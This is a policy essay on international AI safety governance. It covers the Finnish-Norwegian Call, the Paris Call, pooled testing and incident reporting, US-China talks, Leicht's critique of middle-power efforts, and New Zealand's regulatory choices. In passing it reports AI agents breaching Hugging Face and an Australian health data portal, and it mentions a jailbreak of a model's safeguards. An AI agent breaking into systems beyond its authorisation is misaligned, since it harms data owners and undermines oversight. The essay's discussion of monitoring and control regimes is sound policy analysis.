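The Call's wording is weaker than it first appears. Testing is "mandatory" only within protocols that the companies themselves develop, and no authority would punish a company that skipped it. Governments promise only to "explore" an institution. In the launch statement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Stubb went further than the text he had signed and urged UN members to act to create such institutions. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call sets no thresholds, creates no agency and binds nobody.

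Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the agency's compulsory inspections mostly cover states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the sites they choose. An AI agency would need compulsory inspections in the United States and China, which have the models that most need inspecting.

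Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch. Stubb and his prime minister, Petteri Orpo, signed for Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The other nineteen represented one country each: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. No leader signed for the United States, China, Britain, France or any country in Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia.

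"Middle powers" is a loose label for this group. Ten of the twenty countries, including Norway and Finland, have fewer than 10 million people and so count as small states by the UN forum's limit. The group also differs from the one Carney described at Davos because it includes Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies. A coalition of like-minded democracies would have to exclude these three, but a safety coalition has good reason to include the Gulf states, which are building large data centres.

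Nine more countries signed soon after the launch, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. By 2 November there were about 30 signatories, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). The two figures agree, since the first twenty countries and the nine newcomers make 29, or 30 with the Commission.

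In Oceania, Australia signed the Call at once, but New Zealand and the Pacific Island states did not. It is unclear whether any of them are among the nine newcomers, because The Independent Singapore gives only the number, and the signatories Teraz.sk highlights are Norway, Canada, South Africa and several EU members. Signing would be easy for New Zealand, since the Call creates no legal duties and any leader can endorse it.

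Støre and Stubb followed up the signatures with an online meeting on 28 October with leaders from 31 countries. Experts from interested states will now look at ways of making AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*. Romania's foreign minister, Dan Neculăescu, offered to share his country's expertise in thematic groups. These groups matter more than the signature for a country that joins late, because Norway and Finland had settled the text of the Call by the time it opened for endorsement, while the practical arrangements are still undecided.

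### What a coalition could build

Seven weeks after the Call, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced a second text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Companies signed this one alongside governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, added Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone but omitted one of the companies, Japan's Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

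Including the developers produced firmer commitments on some points. They promised to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. On independent testing, their commitment was weaker than the Norwegian and Finnish text, under which evaluators get "sufficient access to assess risks". In Paris the developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with existing arrangements. A company that already lets in a few chosen testers could sign this without changing anything. The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, and the signatories did not agree on any shared limits to acceptable risk.

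A more ambitious coalition could go beyond declarations and set common conditions for market access. Each member would write the same test into its own law and accept results from any other member's laboratory. Medicines regulators already do something similar. In the Access Consortium, Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland divide up the review of a new drug. One agency might assess the laboratory data and another the clinical trials, and each country then decides for itself whether to approve the drug. This saves a medium-sized regulator much of the work. Market-access conditions would be harder to enforce for some AI models, because anyone can download a model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that make it run), while a drug has to be shipped across a border.

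Pooled evaluation would need no new law. Members could specialise, with one country testing whether models help to design pathogens, another whether they can break into computer networks, and Kenya, for example, whether safeguards hold in Swahili. Norway and Britain have agreed to explore sharing testing and evaluation methods between Britain's institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. The Paris signatories also want a public repository of test methods and results, limited to findings that are not sensitive. However, the most useful findings are often sensitive. A detailed report on how a model breaks into power stations is close to a manual for doing it, and Norway might hesitate to send one to every government that signed the Call.

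Members could deal with this by giving security clearance to individuals instead of governments. Hungary has proposed an EU team of independent evaluators with security clearance, along with national contact points for cases where a developer loses control of a model, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. A similar team could serve a wider coalition and give each member only the conclusions that concern it. Getting access to the models is harder. Washington's block on Britain's institute applied to early access, and if testers see a model only after release, millions of people may already be using it.

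Shared incident reports are the easiest of these proposals to start. After the October meeting, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot in which interested countries would try out secure ways of sharing lessons from failures and near misses. He took the idea from aviation, where investigators study near misses to prevent crashes. Since 1976, American pilots have reported their own mistakes to a system run by NASA rather than by the aviation regulator, which funds it. Pilots who report unintentional errors usually escape a penalty. An AI scheme would probably need similar protection, because a hospital is unlikely to report a mistake directly to the authority that can fine it.

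Such a pilot could begin without help from Washington or Beijing, because banks, hospitals and government offices in the member countries use frontier models and see many of their failures first. They would not see failures during a developer's internal tests before release, which is when the July break-ins began. A coalition would learn of those failures only if the company or the victim reported them. The signatories in Paris recognised the value of sharing such reports between companies and governments, but agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

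### A frontier model of their own

The most expensive proposal is for middle powers to train a frontier model together. Finland and Estonia have asked the EU to invest in European frontier models as the basis of Europe's influence over the future of AI. Advocates of joint development often point to Airbus, which France and Germany founded in 1970 because no European firm alone could compete with Boeing.

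The price of a single training run would not stop them. Take a model at California's threshold of 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and large training runs typically achieve perhaps a third of that. The run therefore needs about

10^26 ÷ (⅓ × 10^15) = 3 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or 83 million chip-hours. At two to three dollars an hour that comes to roughly $170 million to $250 million, which twenty governments could easily share. It would take about 39,000 of these chips running for 90 days. Europe's largest public supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips of similar power and could do the job in about five months if nobody else used it.

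But the final training run is only part of the cost. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than the final training of the models it released. A joint project would also need experienced engineers, who can earn more in California. According to the UN scientific panel's figures, if all the countries outside the United States and China pooled their largest clusters, they would still have less than a seventh of the American computing power. Airbus took 33 years to overtake Boeing in annual aircraft deliveries. An AI consortium that took even five years to catch up would be working on models that its rivals had long since replaced.

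A coalition that builds its own model could also make AI less safe. If competition already pushes developers to release models too soon, another competitor could make that worse, and a coalition that had spent billions on a model would be tempted to test it too leniently. Supporters can reply that a government learns to judge developers' claims by training a model itself, and that a model somewhat behind the frontier would still be a fallback if a foreign government cut off access to the best ones. The second argument is stronger because it does not depend on catching up, but it concerns independence rather than safety. Members would improve safety more by spending the same money on evaluators.

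### Why members might not hold together

Governments that sign the same text often want different things from it. Romania's foreign minister spoke about disinformation and military uses of AI, neither of which the Call mentions. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. In early October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems, less than three weeks after von der Leyen had signed a text suggesting a new global institution. The two positions are compatible, since the AI Act applies only to the European market, but they make it unclear how much effort Brussels will put into building that institution.

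The two coalitions also have few members in common. Of the twenty countries that launched the Call, only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway were on the Paris list of 10 November. Germany, Australia and Singapore were among the fifteen missing. Some may not have been invited or may have needed more time, and the declaration remains open, so their absence is weak evidence of a quarrel. Still, a foreign ministry now has two texts to follow, with overlapping aims and different signatories.

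The more serious weakness is that members have a reason to defect once a coalition uses access to its markets as leverage. Suppose ten countries agree to keep out any model that has not passed their test, and a developer will give way only if at least eight of them stand firm. While all ten hold, any one of them can quietly admit the model and lose nothing, because the other nine are enough to make the developer take the test. Its companies also get the model months before their competitors do. A second country can do the same, but if a third does, the developer no longer has any reason to take the test. Each member gains by defecting as long as not too many others do, and none can be sure how many will. Members would then be competing to be the most accommodating, which is the contest Carney described and the coalition was meant to end.

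The EU avoids the problem by having the European Commission, rather than individual members, enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Ireland, where many American technology firms have their European headquarters, therefore cannot offer those firms gentler terms. A coalition of countries such as Norway, Kenya and Singapore is unlikely to give a central body that much authority. A weaker remedy is to reserve benefits such as early warnings and evaluation results for members that follow the agreed rules, so that a country would lose something by breaking them.

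Ties outside the coalition also pull its members apart. Australia, Britain and Canada get much of their intelligence from the United States, and Norway has joined the American-led supply-chain group Pax Silica, according to ArcticToday's *Norway joins the Pax Silica initiative*. These ties are compatible with membership as long as Washington does not object. Defenders of the coalition argue that Norway wants both secure supplies and safe models, and that having friends in Washington may help a country get a hearing there. But if Washington did object, few governments would put a voluntary statement on AI ahead of their main military alliance.

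Critics also doubt that voluntary texts can work. About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, wrote in October that voluntary commitments from industry were not enough, and asked for an international body to oversee containment standards for the most dangerous models and keep a registry of serious incidents. After Paris, BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that nobody yet knew how the signatories would enforce their promises. Supporters answer that voluntary texts often supply the wording for later laws. The definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act, for example, closely follows the one in a non-binding OECD recommendation. This shows how wording spreads, but not that governments take on obligations they would otherwise have refused.

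A treaty would be firmer, but AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies the effects of automated decisions, calls that route too slow. The record supports this view. The Council of Europe's AI treaty had one ratification two years after opening for signature, and the seismologists who began work in 1976 waited twenty years for a treaty. The best answer to this objection is to start the technical work now. Common test methods and a trial of incident reporting would be useful even without a treaty, and would shorten the negotiations if one followed. This argument supports a modest coalition that shares information and expertise, but it does little to show that middle powers could force a developer in California to hold back a dangerous model.

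### Small states at the edge of the club

Middle powers that complain of exclusion can exclude others too. A coalition can act quickly if it stays small, but its founders choose the subjects, write the first draft and decide which expertise counts. Of the ten small states that launched the Call, only Moldova falls outside the World Bank's high-income group. Wealth seems to have mattered more than population in determining who the founders were, perhaps because a rich small state has officials who can respond to a request from Oslo at short notice.

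Supporters can point to open membership and to the demand that countries in all regions have access to trusted evaluation. For example, Sierra Leone, a country of under 10 million people and one of the world's poorest, signed the Paris text alongside Japan and Britain. Signing let Sierra Leone endorse the text, but whether it takes part in the evaluation work will depend on who pays for its experts. The Paris signatories expect the existing network of AI safety institutes to make test results easier for other regions to use, and Australia was the network's only founding member from Oceania.

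A Pacific Island state could reasonably ask for three things before joining either initiative: a place in the working groups while they are still drafting, access to the shared test results, and a warning when a member learns of a serious incident. None of these requires the state to have its own testing laboratory. Australia, which signed the Call and belongs to the Pacific Islands Forum, the region's main political body, could ask on its neighbours' behalf. But they would then depend on Australia to decide what was worth asking for.

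## The case that only the leading AI states can make AI safe

The UN route and the coalition route both assume that governments outside the United States and China can change how companies build frontier models. There are two arguments against this. The first is that safety depends on the least careful frontier developer. Almost all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so, the argument goes, safety depends on American law, Chinese law and a deal between the two governments, and other countries can do little more than urge those governments to act.

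The other argument comes from Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In his January 2026 blog post *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that middle powers cannot constrain frontier AI development and lose goodwill by trying. He wants them to pursue their national interests and focus on how AI affects their own people.

### The least careful developer

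The argument about the least careful developer draws on the economics of public goods, which are benefits that reach everyone whether or not they contributed. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods by whose effort determines how much of the good the world gets. Some depend on the largest single effort. If one country deflects an asteroid, every country is safe. Others depend on the total effort, as slowing climate change does, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted. A third kind depends on the smallest effort. Smallpox could return to any country as long as it circulated in one, so the last natural outbreak, in Somalia in 1977, put other countries at risk too.

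Building frontier models looks most like eradicating smallpox. Suppose ten developers each run an independent risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The risk is 0.1 percent for nine of them and 10 percent for the tenth. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.999⁹, or 10.8 percent. If the nine careful developers halve their risk, the total falls only to 10.4 percent. If the careless one halves its risk, the total falls to 5.9 percent. This result depends on the gap between the developers' risks. If all ten run a 1 percent risk, the total is 9.6 percent and every developer matters equally.

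The comparison with smallpox fails because the two problems need different remedies. The last countries with smallpox mostly lacked money, vaccine and staff, which richer countries could supply. A careless AI developer has plenty of money and staff but lacks a reason to slow down. Somebody has to compel it, and only the government of the country where it trains its models can send in inspectors.

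Other parts of AI safety fall under Barrett's other types. Only one team needs to work out how to test a model for dangerous abilities, provided it publishes the method, and that team could be in Oslo as easily as in San Francisco. Protecting banks and hospitals against misuse requires everyone to take part. The post-quantum encryption standards involved both kinds of work, since a US agency produced them through a single competition but every bank still has to install them. The argument for leaving safety to the leading AI states therefore applies to how companies build and release models, and much less to other parts of AI safety.

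The case also depends on the developers remaining few and staying in the same countries. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards and run a copy, so any country where criminals might do this could be the weakest contributor. Washington and Beijing cannot recall those copies by agreement. But only a rule on publishing the weights would have helped, and for American and Chinese models that rule is still up to the two governments.

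Cheaper training would weaken the argument more. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs $200 million now would cost about $3 million in four years, which a single university could afford. More advanced models would exist by then, but a model dangerous enough to worry governments today would be just as dangerous in 2030. A deal between two governments would therefore work for only a few years before they needed the cooperation of every other country.

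### What Washington can do to a developer

The clearest evidence that an AI company's home government has power other governments lack is an order the US Commerce Department issued on 12 June 2026. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, anywhere, access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had already released. Demir (2026), in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*, relayed an Axios report that officials contacted the company at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to act. The department's letter arrived by 5.30 p.m. and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Fable had reached hundreds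 of millions of people. New Zealand could ban a model within its borders, but could not have it switched off abroad.

The reasons for the recall remain in dispute. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that Anthropic had refused to fix a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards, according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that other public models could find the same minor software bugs. Business Today's *Anthropic had 90 minutes to restrict Claude Fable 5* (2026) relayed a different explanation, that officials suspected a group with ties to China had gained access to Mythos. Axios's source, as Demir reported, said the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. If so, the voluntary testing arrangement missed whatever alarmed officials a few days later. Anthropic says that Britain's AI Security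 Institute also helped test the safeguards, but Washington alone decided on the recall.

The order's legal basis was shaky. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and its published opinions held that remote access to software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On 26 June the department exempted some "trusted partners" from the rule on Mythos 5, and Anthropic confirmed that it could supply the model to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department dropped the licence requirement on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.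 Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that OpenAI also received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The episode shows that Washington can act within an afternoon, but it is less reassuring for anyone hoping that Washington will act on their behalf. As written, the order would have let Americans keep using both models, because export law concerns foreigners. The first customers to get Mythos back were American. A hospital in Auckland that relied on Fable would have lost it for almost three weeks, and no New Zealand official took part in the decision. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process, and none exists.

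Next, on 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Each company promised four layers of checks: controls that watch its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from breaking into other systems, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor to check them again, and an independent board committee to oversee the whole. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the text as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The text names no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

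On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and its board committee "will aim" to have met, according to the White House wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

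Google and Meta signed this accord after not joining the Call for Control, and they later stayed out of Macron's Paris Call. This suggests that the American government can bring in companies that foreign governments cannot. Microsoft, however, signed the Paris Call but not the accord, though its chief executive attended the White House meeting. The accord's deadlines are firmer than anything in the Paris Call, but they are not legally binding.

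### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China's president, Xi Jinping, ended a three-day visit to Washington on 25 September 2026. The two governments announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The White House gave no date for opening the channel. It also did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

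Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that both sides expected to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Afterwards he reported an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That agreement concerns war rather than how companies train or release models. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Three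 days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

Even the modest incident channel depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. The only governments that could make the deal the argument depends on have so far agreed just to talk, and if McGuire is right, that deal is years away.

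### Whether the two would agree, and for whom

In a simple model, two governments each choose how careful their developers must be. Each loses c per unit of its own care, and both gain b per unit of the lower of the two levels. If b is greater than c, neither gains by moving away from a common level alone, so they stay at whatever common level they start from, even a low one. A deal only has to raise both levels together, and then neither government gains by breaking it.

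If getting ahead also has a value, each unit by which one government is less careful than its rival gains it a, at the rival's expense. A government that drops one unit below the agreed level then loses b, saves c and gains a, so it benefits whenever a is greater than b − c. If b is 5 and c is 2, both governments keep the deal when a is 1, but both break it when a is 4 unless somebody is checking. Trump's remarks about the American lead suggest that he puts a high value on getting ahead, and the new chip rules suggest that his officials do too. A frightening accident would raise b, which may be the most likely route to a deal.

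If the two did agree, they would choose the terms. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout for everyone, including countries that had no part in drafting it. It also left the three free to test underground, which they did for decades. France never joined and went on testing in the atmosphere over French Polynesia until 1974. Outsiders can therefore gain a good deal from a bargain among the strongest states, as long as those states share their worry.

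An AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing could leave other countries uninformed. VOA reports that Australia found an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Nothing that Washington and Beijing have announced would oblige either to warn Canberra about such an incident, even though the data were Australian.

A deal would need more from countries outside it than a neutral laboratory. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the chip rules of November cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. If companies can do serious work on rented chips abroad, they could easily get round a training limit that applied only to sites in the two countries. Inspectors would have to visit data centres in places such as Malaysia and the Gulf, and would need the consent of the governments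 there. Those governments could ask for something in return, such as the inspectors' findings.

### Leicht's argument

Leicht addressed his post to AI safety campaigners, and he starts with market-access conditions. Defenders of these conditions say they leave a developer free to build what it likes, as long as the product it sells in Europe complies. Leicht accepts that this is legally true but thinks it makes almost no practical difference, because a developer cannot give up a vital market or build a wholly separate model for it. A European condition on sale therefore works as a European rule on how developers build models in California.

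Leicht then argues that these rules will not hold once they become too burdensome, because developers can get the US administration to pressure the EU. He grants that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models effectively implements the AI Act's safety duties. But he doubts that the EU would enforce the code against serious resistance, or that it adds much to the transparency California's Senate Bill 53 already requires.

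Leicht does not expect a later attempt to go better. He argues that this kind of law works best the first time, when mid-level officials negotiate it out of public view and companies have built their compliance systems before opposition forms. The EU's data protection law had that advantage. But voters and presidents now pay attention to AI, and Washington closely watches who regulates American technology companies. Leicht thinks that even a Democratic administration would not want Europe to keep regulating them.

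He thinks less of international texts, because the UN has no real power over an issue when a major power objects. He credits one paper, by the safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, with admitting that real pressure would require middle powers to threaten to sabotage the critical digital infrastructure of a country that had been their ally. Every member of such an alliance would gain a lot by deserting it, and none could back out safely once it had begun.

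The claim about goodwill concerns both the United States and smaller countries. In the United States, opponents can dismiss safety measures as a European import, and treaties have become harder to get because campaigners announced that they meant to use them to constrain America. In smaller countries, a government short of money and influence distrusts advisers who ask it to use its bargaining power on a global mission, and it then stops listening to them on matters where they could help. People and funding are also scarce, so work on constraining developers takes them away from other work.

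The other work addresses three dangers, and Leicht presents all of it as safety. Criminals may target rich middle powers early, because their governments pay less attention to AI. A worried US government might regulate the models, but a European one would have to fund defences, which others could then use. AI may also move income from middle powers' workers to American companies, which their governments cannot tax as Washington can. Finally, countries that fall behind may start wars or, if they hold part of the chip supply chain, try in desperation to halt AI development. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) makes the positive case for the programme, arguing that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

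Leicht concedes that states with a strong place in the chip supply chain have real leverage, though he says using it would be "economically suicidal". He also allows that middle powers might one day influence AI development as a "third center of gravity" beside the United States and China, if they first grew strong.

### How well the argument has held up

Events since January support Leicht on the main point. No foreign government or group of governments has stopped or delayed the release of an American frontier model, while the US government withdrew two in one afternoon. The Call for Control, which came eight months after the post, asked for a great deal but was not binding on anyone.

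Leicht's evidence from Europe is weaker. The 16-month delay to the AI Act covered high-risk uses, and he says himself that the Act's troubles affect its duties on general-purpose models least. His forecast that Brussels would back down over those duties is reasonable, but a developer facing a real European order would also have to weigh losing its European customers, and his own first premise is that it cannot do without them.

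The claim about goodwill has held up only in part. Safety was easier to dismiss as a European cause before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, American chief executives called for slower development and the White House wanted auditors in the companies. But calls to slow down still meet the suspicion that Leicht describes. Trump said of China in September that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading", and a Canadian or Norwegian proposal to limit training could get the same answer. He would have much less reason to object to a proposal to share test methods or incident reports. Leicht's premises count against forcing developers to change course, but most of what middle powers have proposed, apart from an international institution, does not try to do that.

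A government that takes his advice gives up on changing the models themselves. Kenya and Nigeria have not given up on this, since both have drafted duties for AI providers. The bigger problem is dependence, because a country that builds frontier AI into its tax office and hospitals, as Leicht and Ball recommend, becomes more exposed to an order like the one in June.

Leicht sees that danger, and writes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that the countries that will never have frontier AI should worry most. In an interview with Reed for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he proposed that allied democracies build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, or about 500 times the cost of one training run at California's threshold. He said countries that cannot afford this could tie parts of their industry into American AI development.

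In a published plan, the research group Forethought shares Leicht's fear but draws a different conclusion. It argues that middle powers should keep as much economic and military leverage as they can, above all by insisting on access to frontier AI. They should then use that leverage to ensure that any superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would refuse to help the United States or China strip other countries of power. This would place a condition on how Americans and Chinese build their models, which Leicht thinks outsiders cannot do. Given his remark about a third center of gravity, both want middle powers to gain strength first, but they disagree on whether to plan now for using it.

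The advice suits some states in Oceania better than others. New Zealand is close to Leicht's description of a likely early target, with wealthy residents and few officials working on AI. It could fund defences against fraud and intrusion without anyone's permission. Tonga has no industry that an American developer needs and little money for defensive technology, so it would have to get protection from a neighbour, a donor or the developers themselves.

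## Following foreign rules or writing one's own in New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand has to decide whose AI rules its companies and public agencies should follow. Politicians argued about this before the general election of 7 November 2026. In a radio interview quoted in News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026), David Seymour, the minister for regulation and leader of the free-market party ACT, said he wanted somebody in government to be "monitoring offshore developments and ensuring that we are indeed a fast follower". A fast follower lets other countries write and test rules, then quickly copies the ones that work. The opposition Labour Party had already promised to "lead on New Zealand's terms".

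Australia, the country New Zealand would most naturally follow, has changed its own mind twice since 2024.

### New Zealand's present rules

New Zealand has no AI-specific law. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) published the country's first AI strategy in July 2025. The minister responsible, Shane Reti, acknowledged that no other OECD country had taken so long, according to RNZ's *Government unveils its first-ever national artificial intelligence strategy* (2025).

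MBIE's *Going for Growth* (2025), the Cabinet paper behind the strategy, sets out a "light touch" approach. Existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and human rights apply to AI. If gaps appear, ministers would rather amend those laws than pass a separate AI law. They also want New Zealand's rules to be "no more restrictive than comparator countries in the OECD", though the paper does not name the countries. The government has promised not to regulate more strictly than those countries, but it can still regulate less.

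Alongside the strategy, MBIE issued a 42-page guide for businesses on topics such as detecting bias, measuring accuracy and keeping people in charge of decisions. NZCity reported a critic's complaint that the guide is entirely voluntary. In May 2026 the Ministry for Regulation added a guide for regulators, *Responsible AI in Action* (2026).

The Privacy Commissioner objected in a comment in the Cabinet paper that the strategy covered the benefits of AI well but not the risks. He cited a survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, in which New Zealanders were the least likely to have a high acceptance of AI and four in five of them did not think current regulation was adequate. He wanted an updated Privacy Act and a study of where existing rules fall short, but did not ask for an AI law.

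Other experts wanted more, and in about August 2025 a group of them wrote an open letter asking for AI regulation and a public body responsible for AI. *NZ's approach to AI continues to favour slop over substance* (McGavin, Lensen and Mudgway, 2026), written by three of the signatories, reports that the Greens were the only party to sign. It also cites polling in which 81 percent of New Zealanders thought AI regulation necessary and only 34 percent were willing to trust AI.

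Those figures count against the present policy, but they do not show whether New Zealand should follow foreign rules or write its own. Someone happy for Parliament to copy Australia's law word for word would also tell a pollster that regulation is necessary.

### The case for following

A small country pays more per person for any regulator. If an AI regulator cost $30 million a year, that would be about $5.70 for each of New Zealand's 5.3 million people, but only $1.10 for each of Australia's roughly 28 million. Most of the cost is fixed, because working out how to test a model takes as many specialists in Wellington as in Canberra.

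Specialists are also hard to find. New Zealand has some, and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has access to frontier models and works with their developers, according to the NCSC's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*. But every expert who moves to a new regulator leaves a gap in a hospital, a bank or the cyber agency.

Compatibility matters most to firms that work across borders. In June 2026 the two prime ministers reaffirmed the goal of a single market in which regulatory differences create no significant barriers (Prime Minister of Australia, *Australia-New Zealand Leaders' Meeting 2026*, 2026). Some New Zealand firms already follow foreign AI rules without prompting from their government. *From innovation to implementation* (2024), published on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, reported that businesses were using the EU's AI Act as a yardstick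 for good practice. If the government does nothing, each firm chooses its own yardstick, and a firm that sells only in New Zealand may not use one at all.

Supporters also expect light rules to attract investment. Simon Bridges, who runs the Auckland Business Chamber, said in its *New AI Strategy A Confidence Boost For Kiwi Business* that New Zealand's strategy removed barriers and uncertainty. But Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, argues that clear legal standards will make his country more attractive to investors, Computer Weekly reported. Neither government has shown that its approach brings in more investment. The Cabinet paper's main figure, a gain of up to $75 billion from generative AI by 2038, comes from Accenture and Microsoft, which both sell AI services, and is not an estimate of what regulation would cost.

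The argument for following foreign rules is weakest when those rules change quickly. Suppose that following saves New Zealand $25 million a year compared with writing its own rule, and that the rule prevents $50 million of harm a year. Over five years following saves $125 million, which exceeds the harm from delay as long as New Zealand copies the rule within two and a half years. But AI may change so quickly that the leading country has to rewrite its rule every year, and last year's version may no longer work. A follower that is always a year behind would then suffer $50 million of harm a year to save $25 million.

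New Zealand has been slow so far. It was the last OECD country to publish an AI strategy, and it joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in October 2024, nearly a year after the summit that produced it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued New Zealand’s government declaration on joining Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*. Following foreign rules quickly takes officials who monitor them full-time and a Parliament willing to act on what those officials find. Seymour's proposal covers the need for officials.

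New Zealand would also have to choose whom to follow. In June 2026 the United States invited it to observe a summit of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, on condition that it endorse a statement supporting "a pro-growth regulatory environment". MFAT's *New Zealand invited to attend Pax Silica Summit as an observer* (2026), a briefing by officials at the foreign and business ministries, recommended accepting. The officials thought the statement was broadly consistent with existing policy and hoped to discuss access to frontier models, since New Zealand would probably depend on American ones. The published briefing leaves the ministers' decision blank. Australia, already a member of Pax Silica, later proposed binding duties for frontier developers, so membership does not force a country to copy American policy.

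### The case for leading

In *AI in New Zealand's Interests*, the New Zealand Labour Party says the country should not accept rules made by other governments or technology companies. It promises an Office of AI in the prime minister's department, a senior minister in charge, an online safety regulator and a panel of outside experts. It also promises payment for creators whose work AI companies use, and a person accountable for any government decision that affects someone's access to a service.

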